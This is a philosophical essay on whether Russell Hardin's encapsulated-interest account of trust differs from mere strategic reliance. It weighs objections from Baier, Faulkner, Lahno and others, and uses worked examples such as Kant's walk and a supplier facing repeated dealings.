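# Is trust based on another's interests only strategic reliance? The objection to Russell Hardin's account

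## Trust, reliance and strategic reliance

Trust is an attitude people take towards others they depend on, as a patient does towards a surgeon or a lender towards a borrower. Moral philosophers wrote little about it until the 1980s. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier looked for a general account of the morality of trust relationships in her tradition and found none. Economists, sociologists and political scientists studied trust because they wanted to know why people cooperate, and they often mean something different by the word than philosophers do.

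In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), the political scientist Russell Hardin held that one person trusts another when she thinks he has an interest of his own in taking her interests seriously, usually because he wants their relationship to continue. He called this encapsulated interest. Several philosophers have objected that someone who reasons this way is only relying on another person's incentives, and that trust is something more. To judge the objection, one needs to know what reliance is and what might turn it into trust.

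### Reliance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* takes its definition of reliance from the philosopher Richard Holton, who proposed it in 1994. To rely on something happening is to make plans that assume it will happen. A woman who sets an alarm for six and asks nobody to wake her relies on the clock. She may doubt that it will ring, but she still relies on it if she plans her morning around its ringing.

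This formula does not restrict reliance to people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the weather and a chair as examples. People dress on the supposition that the temperature will not suddenly drop by twenty degrees, and sit down on the supposition that the chair will hold. They can also rely on a person's habits. Immanuel Kant was so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock, and in doing so they relied on him much as the woman relies on her alarm.

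People also rely on one another's fears. Baier imagines a local shop where somebody has deliberately poisoned food on the shelves. Customers with nowhere else to go keep buying there, and they may count on the new security guards to frighten off anyone who would do it again. They no longer trust their fellow shoppers but still rely on them. Hieronymi (2008), following Holton, notes in *The Reasons of Trust* that a confidence trickster can also rely on his victim to do something, and plan his whole scheme around it, without trusting the victim.

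Reliance, then, can be reluctant or cynical, but trust seems to exclude at least reluctance. In *The Problem of Trust*, Faulkner (2017) observes that circumstances can force a person to rely on someone, whereas a person who trusts relies willingly, is optimistic about the other person's motives and takes no precautions. For example, someone who trusts might leave a closed diary on the desk where their partner will see it, or not ask for a second quote when the mechanic says the car needs a lot of work.

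### What trust adds to reliance

Most philosophers have concluded from cases like these that trust is reliance plus what Katherine Hawley, whose own account of trust appeared in 2014, called "some extra factor". They call reliance without this factor, whatever it is, mere reliance. They accept that people speak of trusting a car to start, but regard this as loose talk. Their usual evidence is how people react to failure, since a broken clock disappoints its owner, while a friend who breaks his word may betray her.

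Philosophers have not settled what distinguishes trust from reliance. Baier proposed the trustee's good will towards the truster. Holton proposed the participant stance, from which people resent and thank one another and hold one another responsible. Karen Jones, in her early work, required optimism about the trustee's good will and competence, and an expectation that the trustee will be moved to act by the thought that someone is counting on her. Hawley dropped motives altogether and proposed the truster's belief that the trustee has a commitment to do the thing in question.

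Each proposal fails to fit some cases. Good will looks unnecessary, since people trust strangers without supposing that the strangers wish them well. It also looks insufficient, because a trickster may rely on his victim's good will without trusting the victim. Some philosophers have therefore proposed a moral motive such as integrity, and others have answered that this makes trust more high-minded than it is. Philosophers test each account by describing a case and asking whether it strikes people as trust, then adjust the account to fit. This method has not produced an analysis that matches everyone's intuitions. The choice of motive matters for Hardin because it determines whether an expectation about someone's incentives could ever be enough for trust.

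A minority rejects the view that trust is a kind of reliance. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* starts from the puzzle that people rely when relying seems worthwhile, but do not trust someone because trusting would be worthwhile. A climber with only one rope has an excellent reason to rely on it, but having no other rope is not in itself a reason to think well of it. The paper's solution is that reliance consists in action, while trust consists in a belief about a person that gives grounds for relying on them. This leaves the disagreement with Hardin almost unchanged, because one would still have to ask which beliefs about a person amount to trust, and whether a belief about their interests is among them.

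### The parts of trust

Trust is usually limited to particular matters. Someone may trust a neighbour to water the plants but not to look after a daughter. Hardin therefore described trust as a three-part relation, A trusts B to do X, and most of his critics use the same form or a similar one. Baier preferred to say that A trusts B with some valued thing C. Her wording makes it clearer that a person who looks after something for someone else must use discretion and can go wrong by doing too much. In her example, a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind her intentions.

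The three-part form suits the debate between Hardin and his most relevant critics well enough, because they are arguing about trust in a particular person over a particular matter. Not everybody thinks the form is basic, though. Faulkner has argued elsewhere that an infant simply trusts its mother, with no particular task in mind. Jacopo Domenicucci and Holton have compared trust with love and friendship, which hardly anyone would analyse as three-part relations.

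Trust is an attitude of the truster, while trustworthiness is a property of the trustee, and either can exist without the other. A lender may have good evidence that a borrower will repay her when he is secretly planning to leave without doing so. Her trust is then justified, in the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but not well grounded, because the borrower does not deserve it. An honest borrower, meanwhile, may find no one willing to lend to him. We therefore need to ask both what the truster must believe about the trustee's motives and what those motives must in fact be. On Hardin's account, the truster must think that the trustee has made her interests part of his own, and the trustee is trustworthy if he has.

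Most writers agree that trusting someone means relying on his competence and his willingness. Competence can include moral skill, such as knowing what honesty requires in an awkward situation. Writers disagree about willingness. Some think it is enough that the trustee will be motivated, so the only question is how likely the motive is to exist and to last. Jones called these accounts risk-assessment views, on which a person trusts whenever she judges the risk of relying on someone to be low. Others insist that it matters why the trustee is willing.

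Trusting someone also means accepting vulnerability to them. Baier first defined trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Too much checking therefore seems to undermine trust. If a man trusts another to drive the car straight home but then secretly follows him the whole way, it is hard to say he still trusts him. Yet a parent who buys extra insurance before lending a teenager the car has not stopped trusting the teenager, and nobody has said exactly how much precaution is too much. Social scientists mostly agree that trust involves risk. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), writing on trust in organisations, report that many researchers treat risk, or having something at stake, as a requirement for trust. But vulnerability alone does not distinguish trust from strategic reliance, since a person who counts on another's incentives can lose money too.

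### Francesca and George

Nickel (2017), in *Being Pragmatic about Trust*, gives an example that separates trust from strategic reliance. Francesca can give George $20, which he would use to earn $80, something she can't do by herself. He would then be free to return some of the money or none of it. (The set-up is a version of the Trust Game, which experimenters use to study cooperation.) Francesca is willing to hand over the $20 because she thinks George regards her as an enemy and will give part of the money back to keep his enemies close. She attributes a cunning motive to him and intends to profit from it.

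This is strategic reliance, which means relying on a person because one expects his incentives to lead him to act as one wants. The incentive can be more ordinary than George's. Nickel's other examples of strategic reasons for cooperating include expecting to meet the same person many times again and wanting to protect one's reputation.

Many social scientists would say that Francesca trusts George. The sociologist James Coleman treats trust as a disposition to rely on another person to satisfy a substantial need or interest when the expected gains justify the losses. Diego Gambetta, in a 1988 definition that *The practice of trust* quotes, says that to trust someone is to think it likely enough that he will do something helpful, or at least harmless, for cooperation with him to be worth considering. Francesca meets both conditions. A theorist trying to explain how cooperation starts has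 no obvious reason to treat her $20 differently from the $20 of someone with warmer feelings.

Most philosophers would say that she does not trust George. She is confident enough to part with the money, but she has no faith in his good will, does not expect him to be moved by the mere fact that she depends on him, and does not hold him to any moral standard. Suppose she thinks she has a four in five chance of getting some of the money back, and a second investor, who believes George is fond of her, gives the same odds. On Gambetta's definition, both women stand in the same relation to George, but on Baier's, only the second trusts him, and the first would not trust him even if she thought the odds were higher. Nickel calls accounts like Baier's restrictive, because they limit the motives and reasons that can enter into trust, and accounts like Coleman's unrestrictive. He leans towards less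 restrictive accounts.

Hardin's place in this division is not obvious. The expectation of many future meetings, which Nickel lists among the strategic reasons, is close to the reason Hardin considered typical of trust. Even George's cunning behaviour comes close to what Hardin required. George looks after Francesca's money because he wants to keep dealing with her, so he has his own motive for attending to at least one of her interests. Perhaps that falls short of taking her interests seriously, but if so, a defender of Hardin has to explain why by appealing to the content of George's interests, without adding a kinder motive.

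### Two charges against Hardin

Critics of Hardin make two complaints that are easy to confuse. One, the collapse argument, is that he doesn't distinguish trust from reliance. If trusting a person is just predicting what his interests will make him do, then it is no different from predicting the weather or expecting an alarm clock to ring, and the word "trust" marks no separate attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy comes close to this argument when it concludes that Hardin seems to have described only reliability. It cites him as an example of the writers who accept any motive in the trusted person, the group to which Jones's label of risk assessment applies, but a few paragraphs later it presents him as requiring a particular motive, a certain kind of self-interest.

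Hardin's own writing better supports the second classification. In a passage that Faulkner quotes, Hardin said that for Kant's neighbours to trust him to take his walk would require his "having their interests at heart in deciding to take his walk". Kant walked for reasons of his own, so on Hardin's account the neighbours relied on him but did not trust him. Nickel likewise notes that Hardin and his colleagues Karen Cook and Margaret Levi reserved the word "trust" for relationships between two parties in which one has specific beliefs about the other's motive, and that they also studied the many ways people cooperate without trust. Hardin therefore drew some distinction between trust and other grounds for cooperation.

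The other objection is that Hardin drew the line between trust and reliance in the wrong place. He classed habit and indifference as mere reliance, and counted as trust any case in which the trustee's own interests give him reason to look after the truster's. His critics would reclassify some or all of those cases as reliance. Faulkner argues that to call someone trustworthy is partly to evaluate him, to say that he responds appropriately to another's dependence, whereas an opportunist exploits it. A judgement about where a man's interests lie contains no such evaluation, so Faulkner finds Hardin's account insufficient.

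Answering each of these requires different evidence. One clear case that Hardin counts as reliance without trust is enough to refute the first as a general claim, and Kant's walk looks like such a case. No single example will refute the second, because both sides can agree on every fact about Francesca and George, including what each wants and expects, and still disagree about what to call her attitude. A critic therefore has to show that the distinction between trust and strategic reliance marks a real difference, such as in what the truster can fairly resent or how the trustee will behave once his interests change.

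Hardin held that a person trusts someone when she expects his own interests to make him take hers seriously. Critics such as Baier, Jones, Hawley and Faulkner hold that this expectation is not enough for trust. The two sides disagree over what must be added to reliance to make it trust, and so over whether someone who relies on another's incentives trusts him at all, even if she has judged those incentives well.

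## Encapsulated interest: what Hardin's account requires

Hardin defined encapsulated interest on the first page of *Trust and Trustworthiness*, where he called it one of the most important and common reasons for thinking someone trustworthy. In the central sentence, quoted by the digital records research project InterPARES Trust, he writes that the trustee wants the relationship to continue and "therefore" has his own interest in attending to the truster's interests. Hardin thus requires the trustee to look after the truster's interests because he values the relationship. A trustee who values the relationship but does what the truster wants for some unrelated reason doesn't meet this requirement.

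In *Internet Capital*, an essay on cooperation online, Hardin (2004) illustrated his account with two people who regularly do things for each other. One of them is quite sure that the other values this enough to want it to continue, so she trusts him. She need not believe that he will never let her down, only that he has a strong interest in not doing so.

From these passages one can draw up the conditions on which A trusts B to do X in Hardin's sense:

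- A has a particular person and a particular matter in mind.
- A believes that B has an interest of his own in taking her interests in that matter into account.
- A believes that B has this interest because of his tie to her, typically because he wants their dealings to continue.
- A believes that the interest is strong, though perhaps not strong enough to guarantee that he will do X.
- A stands to lose something if he doesn't.

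These conditions cover B's willingness but not his competence, which is a separate matter. Hardin thought people often judge competence badly. He remarked that his own students often could not tell whether a teacher knew the subject, only whether the teacher moved or entertained them.

A can be wrong about B's interests and still trust him. Hardin (1992), in *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust*, criticized rational-choice accounts, among others, for basing trust on objective assessments of risk and benefit, because people have to choose with the knowledge they have. Someone whose early dealings went badly may be unable to trust a man whom a luckier person would trust at once, and may miss exchanges that would have benefited both.

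According to Hardin, nobody speaks of trusting a man who acts at gunpoint because trust requires that A stand to lose something, and there is hardly any risk that the man will refuse. Farrell (2004), in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, used the same example against the philosopher Lawrence Becker, who had argued that trust of Hardin's sort is ultimately no different from knowledge and power. Farrell replied that the gunman has power over his victim and knows exactly where the victim's interests lie, but that this degree of certainty makes trust irrelevant.

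But certainty seems the wrong explanation. Suppose the gun is old, and both men know it fails one time in five. The gunman now runs a risk, but he still doesn't trust his victim. Hardin's condition about the relationship explains this case better, because the victim complies to get away and places no value on further dealings with the gunman. Hardin therefore had a good reason for excluding threats, though not the one he gave.

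### Other grounds for trust

People most commonly count someone else's interests among their own because they want the relationship to continue, but Cook describes another reason in *Trust in Society*. B may identify with A so closely that he values her welfare highly for itself. Cook argues that the account therefore fits mothers and children, and people in intimate relationships, even if some readers dislike the word "interest". She leaves out acts of pure altruism, which people perform only because they are right, but suspects that many apparent examples would, on closer analysis, resemble encapsulated interest.

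Hardin was more accommodating about morality in 2004, when he found it credible that A might trust B because B is morally committed to keeping his agreements, or is committed to being someone others can rely on. He thought such trust much rarer than trust based on encapsulated interest, but offered no evidence of how common either is. He also noted that if B is honest by character, he is honest with everyone, so if one person trusts him and another distrusts him, one of them must be mistaken. With encapsulated interest, both can be right, because B may value his dealings with only one of them.

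It is harder to say whether relying on someone's concern for reputation counts as trust. Hardin elsewhere allowed that this concern can lead a man to take a customer's interests seriously, since other customers will hear how he treated her. Yet a description of *Cooperation Without Trust?*, Hardin's 2005 book with Cook and Levi, on the bookselling site SlugBooks gives concern for reputation in a small community as an example of cooperation without trust. Perhaps the answer depends on what the concern makes a person attend to. A builder who wants to be known for understanding his clients has to find out what they need, but if he only wants to be known for never breaking a contract, he can just read the contract.

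Hardin did not deny that people also trust out of love or out of faith in another person's conscience, so examples of such trust do not refute his account. His critics have to show that a person can meet all of Hardin's conditions and still not trust.

### Kant's walk and driving on the right

Kant's neighbours could predict his walk very reliably, but Hardin denied that they trusted him to take it. (Baier had earlier used the same example to make a point about good will.) Suppose Kant learns that the baker across the street puts his loaves in the oven when he sees Kant pass. Kant wants to stay on good terms with the baker, so he now walks even on days when he would rather stay indoors. The baker's prediction is no more accurate than before, but on Hardin's account the baker can now trust Kant, because Kant has his own reason to take the baker's interests into account.

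Faulkner explains the original example by saying that the neighbours would have to see Kant's walk as at least partly a response to their dependence on him. This condition is stronger than Hardin's, because a man can serve someone's interests to keep a relationship going without being moved by the mere fact that she depends on him. Jones, not Hardin, made that responsiveness a condition of trust. Hardin's own phrase, that Kant would need to have his neighbours' interests "at heart", also suggests more affection than his definition requires, since Kant's liking for the baker's bread would be enough to meet it.

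Two people's interests can also coincide without either person taking account of the other's. Hardin discusses driving on the right as a self-sustaining convention, because once people have adopted it, complying is in each person's own interest. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to avoid a crash, and each can rely completely on the other's wish to stay alive. But the oncoming driver keeps to his side for his own sake, and would do so even if the lorry coming towards him had nobody in it. His interests therefore coincide with the other driver's but do not encapsulate them.

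One way to distinguish encapsulated from coincident interests is to imagine that the truster's interests change while everything else stays the same. A person who encapsulates those interests has a reason to adjust to the change, but a person whose interests merely coincided with them does not. If the baker starts needing his signal an hour later, the obliging Kant has some reason to walk an hour later, or at least to send word, while the Kant of the original story has none. Similarly, if one driver would, for private reasons, prefer the other to keep left, the other has no reason to oblige her.

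Hardin's sketch of how cooperation developed separates reliability from trust in the same way. He follows David Hume in describing very small societies without government, where people have little worth stealing and can see what everyone else is doing. Hume remarked that a Native American of his day had little temptation to take another man's hut, since he already had one. Hardin calls the members of such societies "basically reliable" and attributes this to their watching one another. He thought trust arose when people had to rely on many others they did not know. This history is more a plausible reconstruction than a record of events, but Hardin would not have told it this way if he had thought that trusting people was just predicting them.

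### A supplier and his customer

Hardin's typical case, in which the trustee wants to keep dealing with the truster, lends itself to arithmetic. Suppose a supplier earns 10 from each round of honest dealing with a customer. In any round he can instead cheat and take 60, after which she never deals with him again. After each honest round there is a probability d that another will follow. If he always deals honestly, he can expect to earn

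10 + 10d + 10d² + … = 10/(1 − d).

He does at least as well by dealing honestly as by cheating when this sum is at least 60, which requires d to be at least 5/6. With d at 0.9, honest dealing is worth 100 to him. With d at 0.8, it is worth only 50, so he does better by cheating. He faces the same choice in every round, so if he gains nothing by cheating today, he gains nothing by planning to cheat later.

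The required probability rises with the temptation. If the supplier could take 600 by cheating, d would have to be at least 59/60. Hardin made a similar point about large sums by asking who would sell a house in exchange for a legally unenforceable promise of monthly payments over twenty years. He concluded that even people who deal with each other regularly cannot trust one another with very large amounts.

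Suppose both sides know there will be exactly 100 rounds. In the last round, the supplier would earn 10 by dealing honestly and 60 by cheating, and he has no further business to lose, so he cheats. The customer foresees this and refuses to deal in that round. The ninety-ninth round then becomes the last in which they might deal, so the same reasoning applies to it, and so on back to the first. They therefore never deal, although honest dealing over all 100 rounds would have earned the supplier 1,000. Faulkner observes that a fixed end undoes the reasons for cooperating just as a single meeting does, and he treats this dependence on continuing exchange as a weakness in Hardin's account.

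Hardin could accept most of this. He said that nobody can have relationships of this kind with vast numbers of people, and that trust as encapsulated interest therefore cannot govern all of our dealings. Where such trust is not possible, people can turn to the law or to third parties who vouch for a stranger. A harder case for him is a supplier who secretly decides to retire at the end of the month. The customer has the same beliefs as before and equally good evidence for them, but the supplier no longer has the interest that made him trustworthy, even though his feelings about her have not changed.

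The arithmetic does not show that the supplier has encapsulated the customer's interests. The payoffs are all his earnings, and the formula leaves out how she fares. The same formula applies to a fisherman who can take 10 tonnes of fish from a lake every season or empty it at once for 60 tonnes. If the authorities renew his licence each season with probability d, he too should hold back when d is at least 5/6. But he isn't taking the lake's interests into account, because it has none.

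Other arrangements produce the same honest behaviour without any tie to the customer. An inspector might weigh the supplier's deliveries and shut him down if he cheats. Or the supplier might leave a deposit of 55 that he forfeits by cheating, so that cheating brings him only 5 and honesty is more profitable even in a known last round. Economists call devices like the deposit credible commitments. The Russell Sage Foundation, which published Hardin's book with Cook and Levi, prints an endorsement of it in which "credible commitments" and encapsulated interest are two names for the same thing. If they were the same, the collapse argument would be hard to resist, because a supplier who has left a deposit need not think about what his customer wants beyond the terms for getting the deposit back.

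Hardin's own remarks suggest otherwise. He described third-party certification as a way to get trustworthy behaviour from people whom we "would not trust" in any strong sense. Farrell builds on Hardin's work in *The Political Economy of Trust* and similarly argues that it becomes difficult to speak meaningfully of trust if institutional incentives explain everything people do.

Hardin's account requires more than a matching incentive, because the supplier must also let the customer's interests guide him. Suppose a storm delays a shipment, and he knows that she will lose a large order if nobody warns her. Their contract doesn't mention storms. If he fears only the inspector, who checks only weight, he has no reason to call her. But if he wants her to come back, he does have a reason, since she will remember whether he called. His matching incentive becomes an encapsulated interest because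 it gives him a reason to ask what would be good for her, including in situations that neither of them foresaw.

But he has this incentive only where neglecting her interests might lose him her business. If he can neglect one of them without her ever finding out, the wish to keep her as a customer gives him no reason to attend to it.

The close identification that Cook describes has no such limit. Suppose the supplier is the customer's brother, that cheating her would cost her 100, and that he counts each unit of her loss as six-tenths of a unit of his own. His gain of 60 from cheating is then cancelled by the 60 he counts for her loss, so cheating is worth 0 to him and dealing honestly is worth 10. He stays honest in a known last round, and he would do so even if she could never discover the fraud. He cares about her interests themselves, whereas they matter to the ordinary supplier only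 because they affect whether she returns. Hardin counted both men as encapsulating her interests, but his critics have little reason to object to the brother, so their objection is to counting the ordinary supplier.

### Whether Hardin held a risk-assessment view

For Gambetta and Coleman, whether the customer trusts the supplier does not depend on why he is honest. Gambetta asks only whether she thinks his honesty likely enough to make cooperation worth considering. Coleman has her weigh gains against losses. If she would gain 20 from honest delivery and lose 30 from fraud, relying on the supplier is worthwhile when she puts the chance of honesty above 3/5. If she puts it at 9/10, Gambetta and Coleman can say that she trusts him, whether he is honest because he fears the inspector, wants to keep his deposit, wants her to come back or is fond of her. Hardin would say so only if she believes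 that he takes her interests into account because he wants her to come back or is fond of her.

*The practice of trust* presents the two positions as closer than this. It treats Levi's account of trust, which she took from Hardin, as an extension of Gambetta's that differs in what leads a person to her expectation. On this reading, the trustee's interests are evidence the customer uses to estimate how likely he is to be honest, and her trust is that estimate. Hardin's 1992 article somewhat supports this reading, since it describes close, repeated relationships as only one source of the knowledge people use to decide whom to trust. But Kant's walk counts heavily against it, because in that case a very confident estimate was not enough for trust.

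The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Hardin both among risk-assessment views and among theories that require a particular motive, where it adds that mere reliance lacks the expectation he describes. The first listing is understandable, because much of his argument concerns how strong an interest is and how long it will last, which are questions a writer on risk would ask. But Hardin asked them about a restricted set of motives, while the encyclopedia says that on risk-assessment views a person is trustworthy if he is willing "for whatever reason". Jones's complaint that risk-assessment views leave out the difference between trust and mere reliance therefore applies more clearly to Gambetta than to Hardin.

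The book Hardin wrote with Cook and Levi weakens the case for the stricter reading. Woodruff (2008), in *Book review*, quotes its definition that one party trusts another when she thinks he "has incentive to act in his or her interest" or to take those interests to heart. Because of the "or", the supplier who fears the inspector and the one who has left a deposit both count as trusted. Woodruff doubts that incentives can "whisper to the heart". Cook's summary of Hardin's chapter in *Trust in Society* contains an "or" similar to the one in the definition.

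The statements Hardin wrote alone, in 2002 and 2004, contain no such alternative and fit what he said about Kant. They are the better guide to his view. The collapse argument fails against them because they exclude habit, coincident interests and the fear of inspectors, but they do not exclude strategic reliance. A customer who counts on her supplier's wish for more business expects his incentives to make him act as she wants, and Hardin would say that she also trusts him.

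## Good will and betrayal: Baier's objection and Hardin's answer

Philosophers who follow Baier would say that the customer who counts on her supplier's wish for more business has judged him well and still does not trust him. She relies on his interests and not on his good will, so if he cheats her she may be disappointed but has no cause to feel betrayed. Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

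1. Trust differs from mere reliance.
2. The difference is that a person who trusts is open to betrayal, while a person who merely relies is open only to disappointment.
3. Nobody can betray a person who was not relying on his good will.
4. On Hardin's account, a truster may rely on nothing but the trustee's self-interest.
5. So Hardin counts as trust what is only mere reliance.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so Hardin has to reject one of them. He cannot answer the objection by pointing out that he excluded habit, threats and coincident interests, because Baier excluded them too.

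Baier's 1986 paper predates Hardin's account, so she did not aim this argument at him. She states without qualification that people can go on relying where they no longer trust, which is premise 1. She comes close to premise 2 when she writes that the trusting can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed", though this wording allows for a milder injury than betrayal. She says only that the difference between trust and reliance "seems" to lie in good will, and she does not say that this is why trust can be betrayed.

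The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the connection for Baier, taking her view to be that betrayal is the fitting response to someone we relied on to act from good will, as opposed to ill will, selfishness or indifferent habit. The encyclopedia added "selfishness". Baier's own list of contrasting motives is habit, fear, anger, other motives compatible with ill will, and motives not directed at the truster at all. Premise 4 also comes from later writers. The encyclopedia classes Hardin's trustee as self-interested, but it uses a counterexample, not these steps, to conclude that Hardin describes only reliability.

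### Kant, the poisoners and the shopkeeper

If Kant sleeps in one morning, the neighbours who time their day by his walk will be disappointed with him, but in Baier's view he has not let them down, because he never walked for their sake. The would-be poisoners in the local shop do think about their fellow customers, but they are restrained by fear of the security guards and may hate the people they spare. Baier adds comedians, advertisers, blackmailers, kidnappers and terrorists, who all need other people to react in a certain way. A comedian depends on his audience's sense of humour, but an audience that doesn't laugh has not betrayed him.

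Hardin, who made nearly the same point about Kant, could accept all of this. Baier's example of a shopkeeper is a harder test for Hardin's account. The customers rely on the shopkeeper's concern for profit to make him guard against poisoners, but they may also trust him to want them unharmed, as long as that does not get in the way of his profits. Baier says that trust is often mixed with other kinds of reliance, and that the good will involved may be minimal.

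A customer can therefore know that the shopkeeper wants her money and still trust him. Three cases show how much minimal good will adds to his concern for profit. If a jar arrives with a broken seal, and anyone it poisoned would trace it to the shop, concern for profit is enough to make him throw it away. Suppose instead that two mills offer him flour at the same price, one mill is cleaner, and no customer will ever know which he chose. He would choose the cleaner mill if he wanted his customers unharmed, but might choose either if he were indifferent. Finally, suppose a cheap preservative will shorten a few customers' lives without anyone ever suspecting the shop. Concern for profit favours buying it, and his good will won't stop him if he wants his customers unharmed only when that costs him nothing.

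Of these three decisions, minimal good will affects only the shopkeeper's choice of flour, where he loses nothing by being kind. Customers most need to be able to trust him about the preservative, and in that decision he is as dangerous as a man with no good will. A defender of Baier could answer that trust concerns how he regards his customers, and that his choice of flour shows he gives their safety some weight. That seems right, but it makes the difference between Baier's shopkeeper and Hardin's trustee rather small.

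The gap between Baier and Hardin may even close. A village shopkeeper who hopes to see his regulars again wants them unharmed, at least so that they can keep buying from him. If wanting their safety as a means to something else counts as minimal good will, Hardin's trustee has it and premise 4 is false. Baier probably meant more than this, because she mentions the want separately from the concern for profit, as something the customers "also" trust him for. In the flour example, this separate want would give the shopkeeper a reason to prefer the cleaner mill, which he would not have if he valued his customers' safety only for their business.

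Baier discusses self-interested motives further in her Tanner lectures, *Trust* (1991). She describes a wife who counts on her husband's fidelity because she controls the money and he knows that she has reliable spies. The wife relies on her power over him and does not trust him. Baier also considers someone who does what others trust him to do only because he fears severe consequences if he is found out. If they learned this, she says, they would have good enough reason to stop trusting him, though they might go on relying on him.

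This nearly describes Hardin's ordinary supplier, who gains by honesty only because his customer would leave if she caught him cheating. Baier thinks the customer should stop trusting him once she knows that this is his only reason for honesty, while Hardin thinks that knowing it may be why she trusts him.

Baier reaches this verdict because she thinks trustworthiness replaces the constant recalculation of what one can get away with. The supplier's honesty depends on such a calculation, so a careful customer has to watch his prospects. Good will can fade too, and a careful wife might watch for signs of that. But the supplier's motive can disappear because of events that have nothing to do with his customer, such as a decision to retire. If he wished her well, retiring alone would not change that.

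Another of Baier's objections does not apply to Hardin's account. She says that it would be ironic, if not sour, to trust a man to remember one's birthday because his bank has a standing order to send the same flowers every year. In her view, trusting people means letting them decide how best to look after some part of one's welfare and waiting for the results. Hardin's supplier makes such decisions, for example when he warns his customer about the delayed shipment.

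### Hardin's answer of 1991

In 1991, Hardin answered by doubting premise 1. He asked whether trusting a person really differs from relying on him. When one person relies on another, she relies on him in particular, because her reason is her experience of him, not of people in general.

This does separate some cases. Baier's shoppers know nothing about the individuals in the aisles, only that most people fear guards, whereas a customer of ten years knows her supplier. But people also have experience of particular objects. A man who has owned the same van for fifteen years knows how to start it in a frost, and would not rely on any other van in the same way, but he still does not trust it in the sense philosophers mean.

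Experience of a particular person does not always bring trust either. Lahno (2004), in *Three Aspects of Interpersonal Trust*, gives the example of a burglar who relies on the local policeman's incompetence. Lahno directs the example at Gambetta's definition of trust, but it also applies here. Although the burglar does not trust the policeman, he may have studied him for years and be unwilling to risk a break-in on any other officer's beat.

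By 2002 Hardin had a better reply to the burglar example. The burglar relies on the policeman but does not trust him, because the policeman has no interest in looking after the burglar's interests. Hardin thereby accepted that trust differs from reliance and said where the difference lies. He could not consistently use this difference to exclude Kant's walk as a case of trust and also deny that it exists. His later account is therefore better off without his 1991 answer, unless he meant only that Baier had put the difference in the wrong place.

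### Lahno's rejoinder

Lahno distinguishes two replies to the charge that an account like Gambetta's leaves out the difference between trust and reliance. The first is that there is no clear difference, or none that matters for explaining how people deal with one another. Lahno places Hardin among those who give this reply, citing Hardin's articles of 1992 and 1996. The second is to admit the difference and specify what a truster must expect, as Baier did. Lahno himself argues that the difference matters and lies in an emotional attitude that shapes what a trusting person believes.

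Lahno gives the example of a woman accused of a crime whose friend believes she is innocent, although he has no special evidence and everyone else who knows the same facts thinks otherwise. If trust leads him to his belief, it cannot simply be the belief. Lahno expects Hardin to answer that the friend does have private information, from years of knowing her. That is a good answer in most real cases, and it is hard to think of a friendship that would test it, because anyone close enough to trust her this way will also know things about her that others do not.

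Lahno's other argument does not depend on friendship. Two scientists working on similar problems can share their unpublished findings or hold them back. If both share, each gets 3, and if both hold back, each gets 0. If only one shares, he gets −1 and the other gets 2. Each scientist therefore does better to share if the other shares, and to hold back if the other holds back. Let q be the probability that the other will share. Sharing is then worth

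3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1,

and holding back is worth 2q, so sharing is better when q is more than 1/2.

Suppose each knows these payoffs and knows that the other knows them. Neither can work out from this whether q is more than 1/2, because q depends on what the other expects him to do, which depends on what the other thinks he expects. Sharing would be best for both, but holding back is safer. Lahno concludes that they need a shared norm about what the situation calls for, and that at least some people must feel bound by the norm and see others as bound by it.

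The supplier and his customer face the same difficulty because, as Lahno notes, indefinitely repeated games usually have more than one equilibrium. The calculation that favours honesty assumes that she will come back after an honest round. If the supplier expects her to leave whatever he does, he cheats, just as he would in a known last round. If she expects this, she never places an order. His interest in continuing the relationship therefore depends on his expecting her to come back, and her willingness to come back depends on her expecting him to be honest. Neither can derive these expectations from the payoffs alone.

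After twenty honest rounds they have plenty of evidence, and Hardin's appeal to experience of a particular person explains a good deal. It explains less about the first order, though the customer can keep that order small. Lahno also concedes that once a norm is in place, other people may cooperate simply because they have noticed that it works. His argument therefore gives social scientists a reason to care about the emotional side of trust, which they might otherwise have dismissed as irrelevant. It does not show that a customer who relies on her supplier's interests after years of honest dealing fails to trust him.

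### Whether a business interest can be betrayed

Premise 3 needs a case in which the truster expected no good will. Suppose the customer has always believed that her supplier is honest only because he wants her business. He decides to retire, tells nobody, and sends her a last shipment of worthless goods. She would be more than disappointed. She might well blame her own judgement, as someone who misread a weather forecast would, but she would also be angry with him, and with good reason, because he has defrauded her.

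A person can be angry at being wronged without feeling betrayed. A pickpocket, for example, wrongs his victim but does not betray her. If the supplier betrayed his customer, he must have done something to her that a thief who broke into her warehouse would not have done. Most obviously, he may have encouraged her to rely on him, perhaps by telling her that she could count on this shipment, knowing that she would pay in advance because he said so.

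Baier reports a principle from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon that applies to the telephone call. Roughly, if one person deliberately assures another that he will do something, knowing that she wants this assurance, he must do it unless she releases him or some special justification excuses him. The principle does not require her to believe that he wishes her well. Even if she thinks he is a cold man who keeps his word to get more orders, he still owes her the shipment. If he breaks his word, she can fairly say that he betrayed her trust, so premise 3 is false as stated.

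Some of Baier's own examples support the same conclusion. She says that people who lay down their arms and put out a white flag trust their enemies not to fire on them, and that in Britain burglars and police used to trust each other not to carry deadly weapons. Soldiers who fire on men they have allowed to surrender commit treachery in the full sense, though nobody supposed they were fond of the enemy. If Baier replied that respecting a white flag is itself minimal good will, then good will could be little more than a willingness to follow the rules, and Hardin's supplier may have that.

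Even so, the telephone call does not rescue Hardin. It explains the betrayal by the supplier's assurance, and his interest in her business plays no part in the explanation. A supplier with no such interest would betray her just as badly by giving the same assurance and breaking it. Now take the call away. The supplier has never assured her of anything, even tacitly, and she has simply worked out for herself that cheating would not pay him. The fraud is still a fraud, but it is much less clear that he has betrayed her. Her belief about his interests, which is all that Hardin asks for, does not seem to make the difference. (Hawley goes on to replace good will with commitment, partly because of cases of this kind.)

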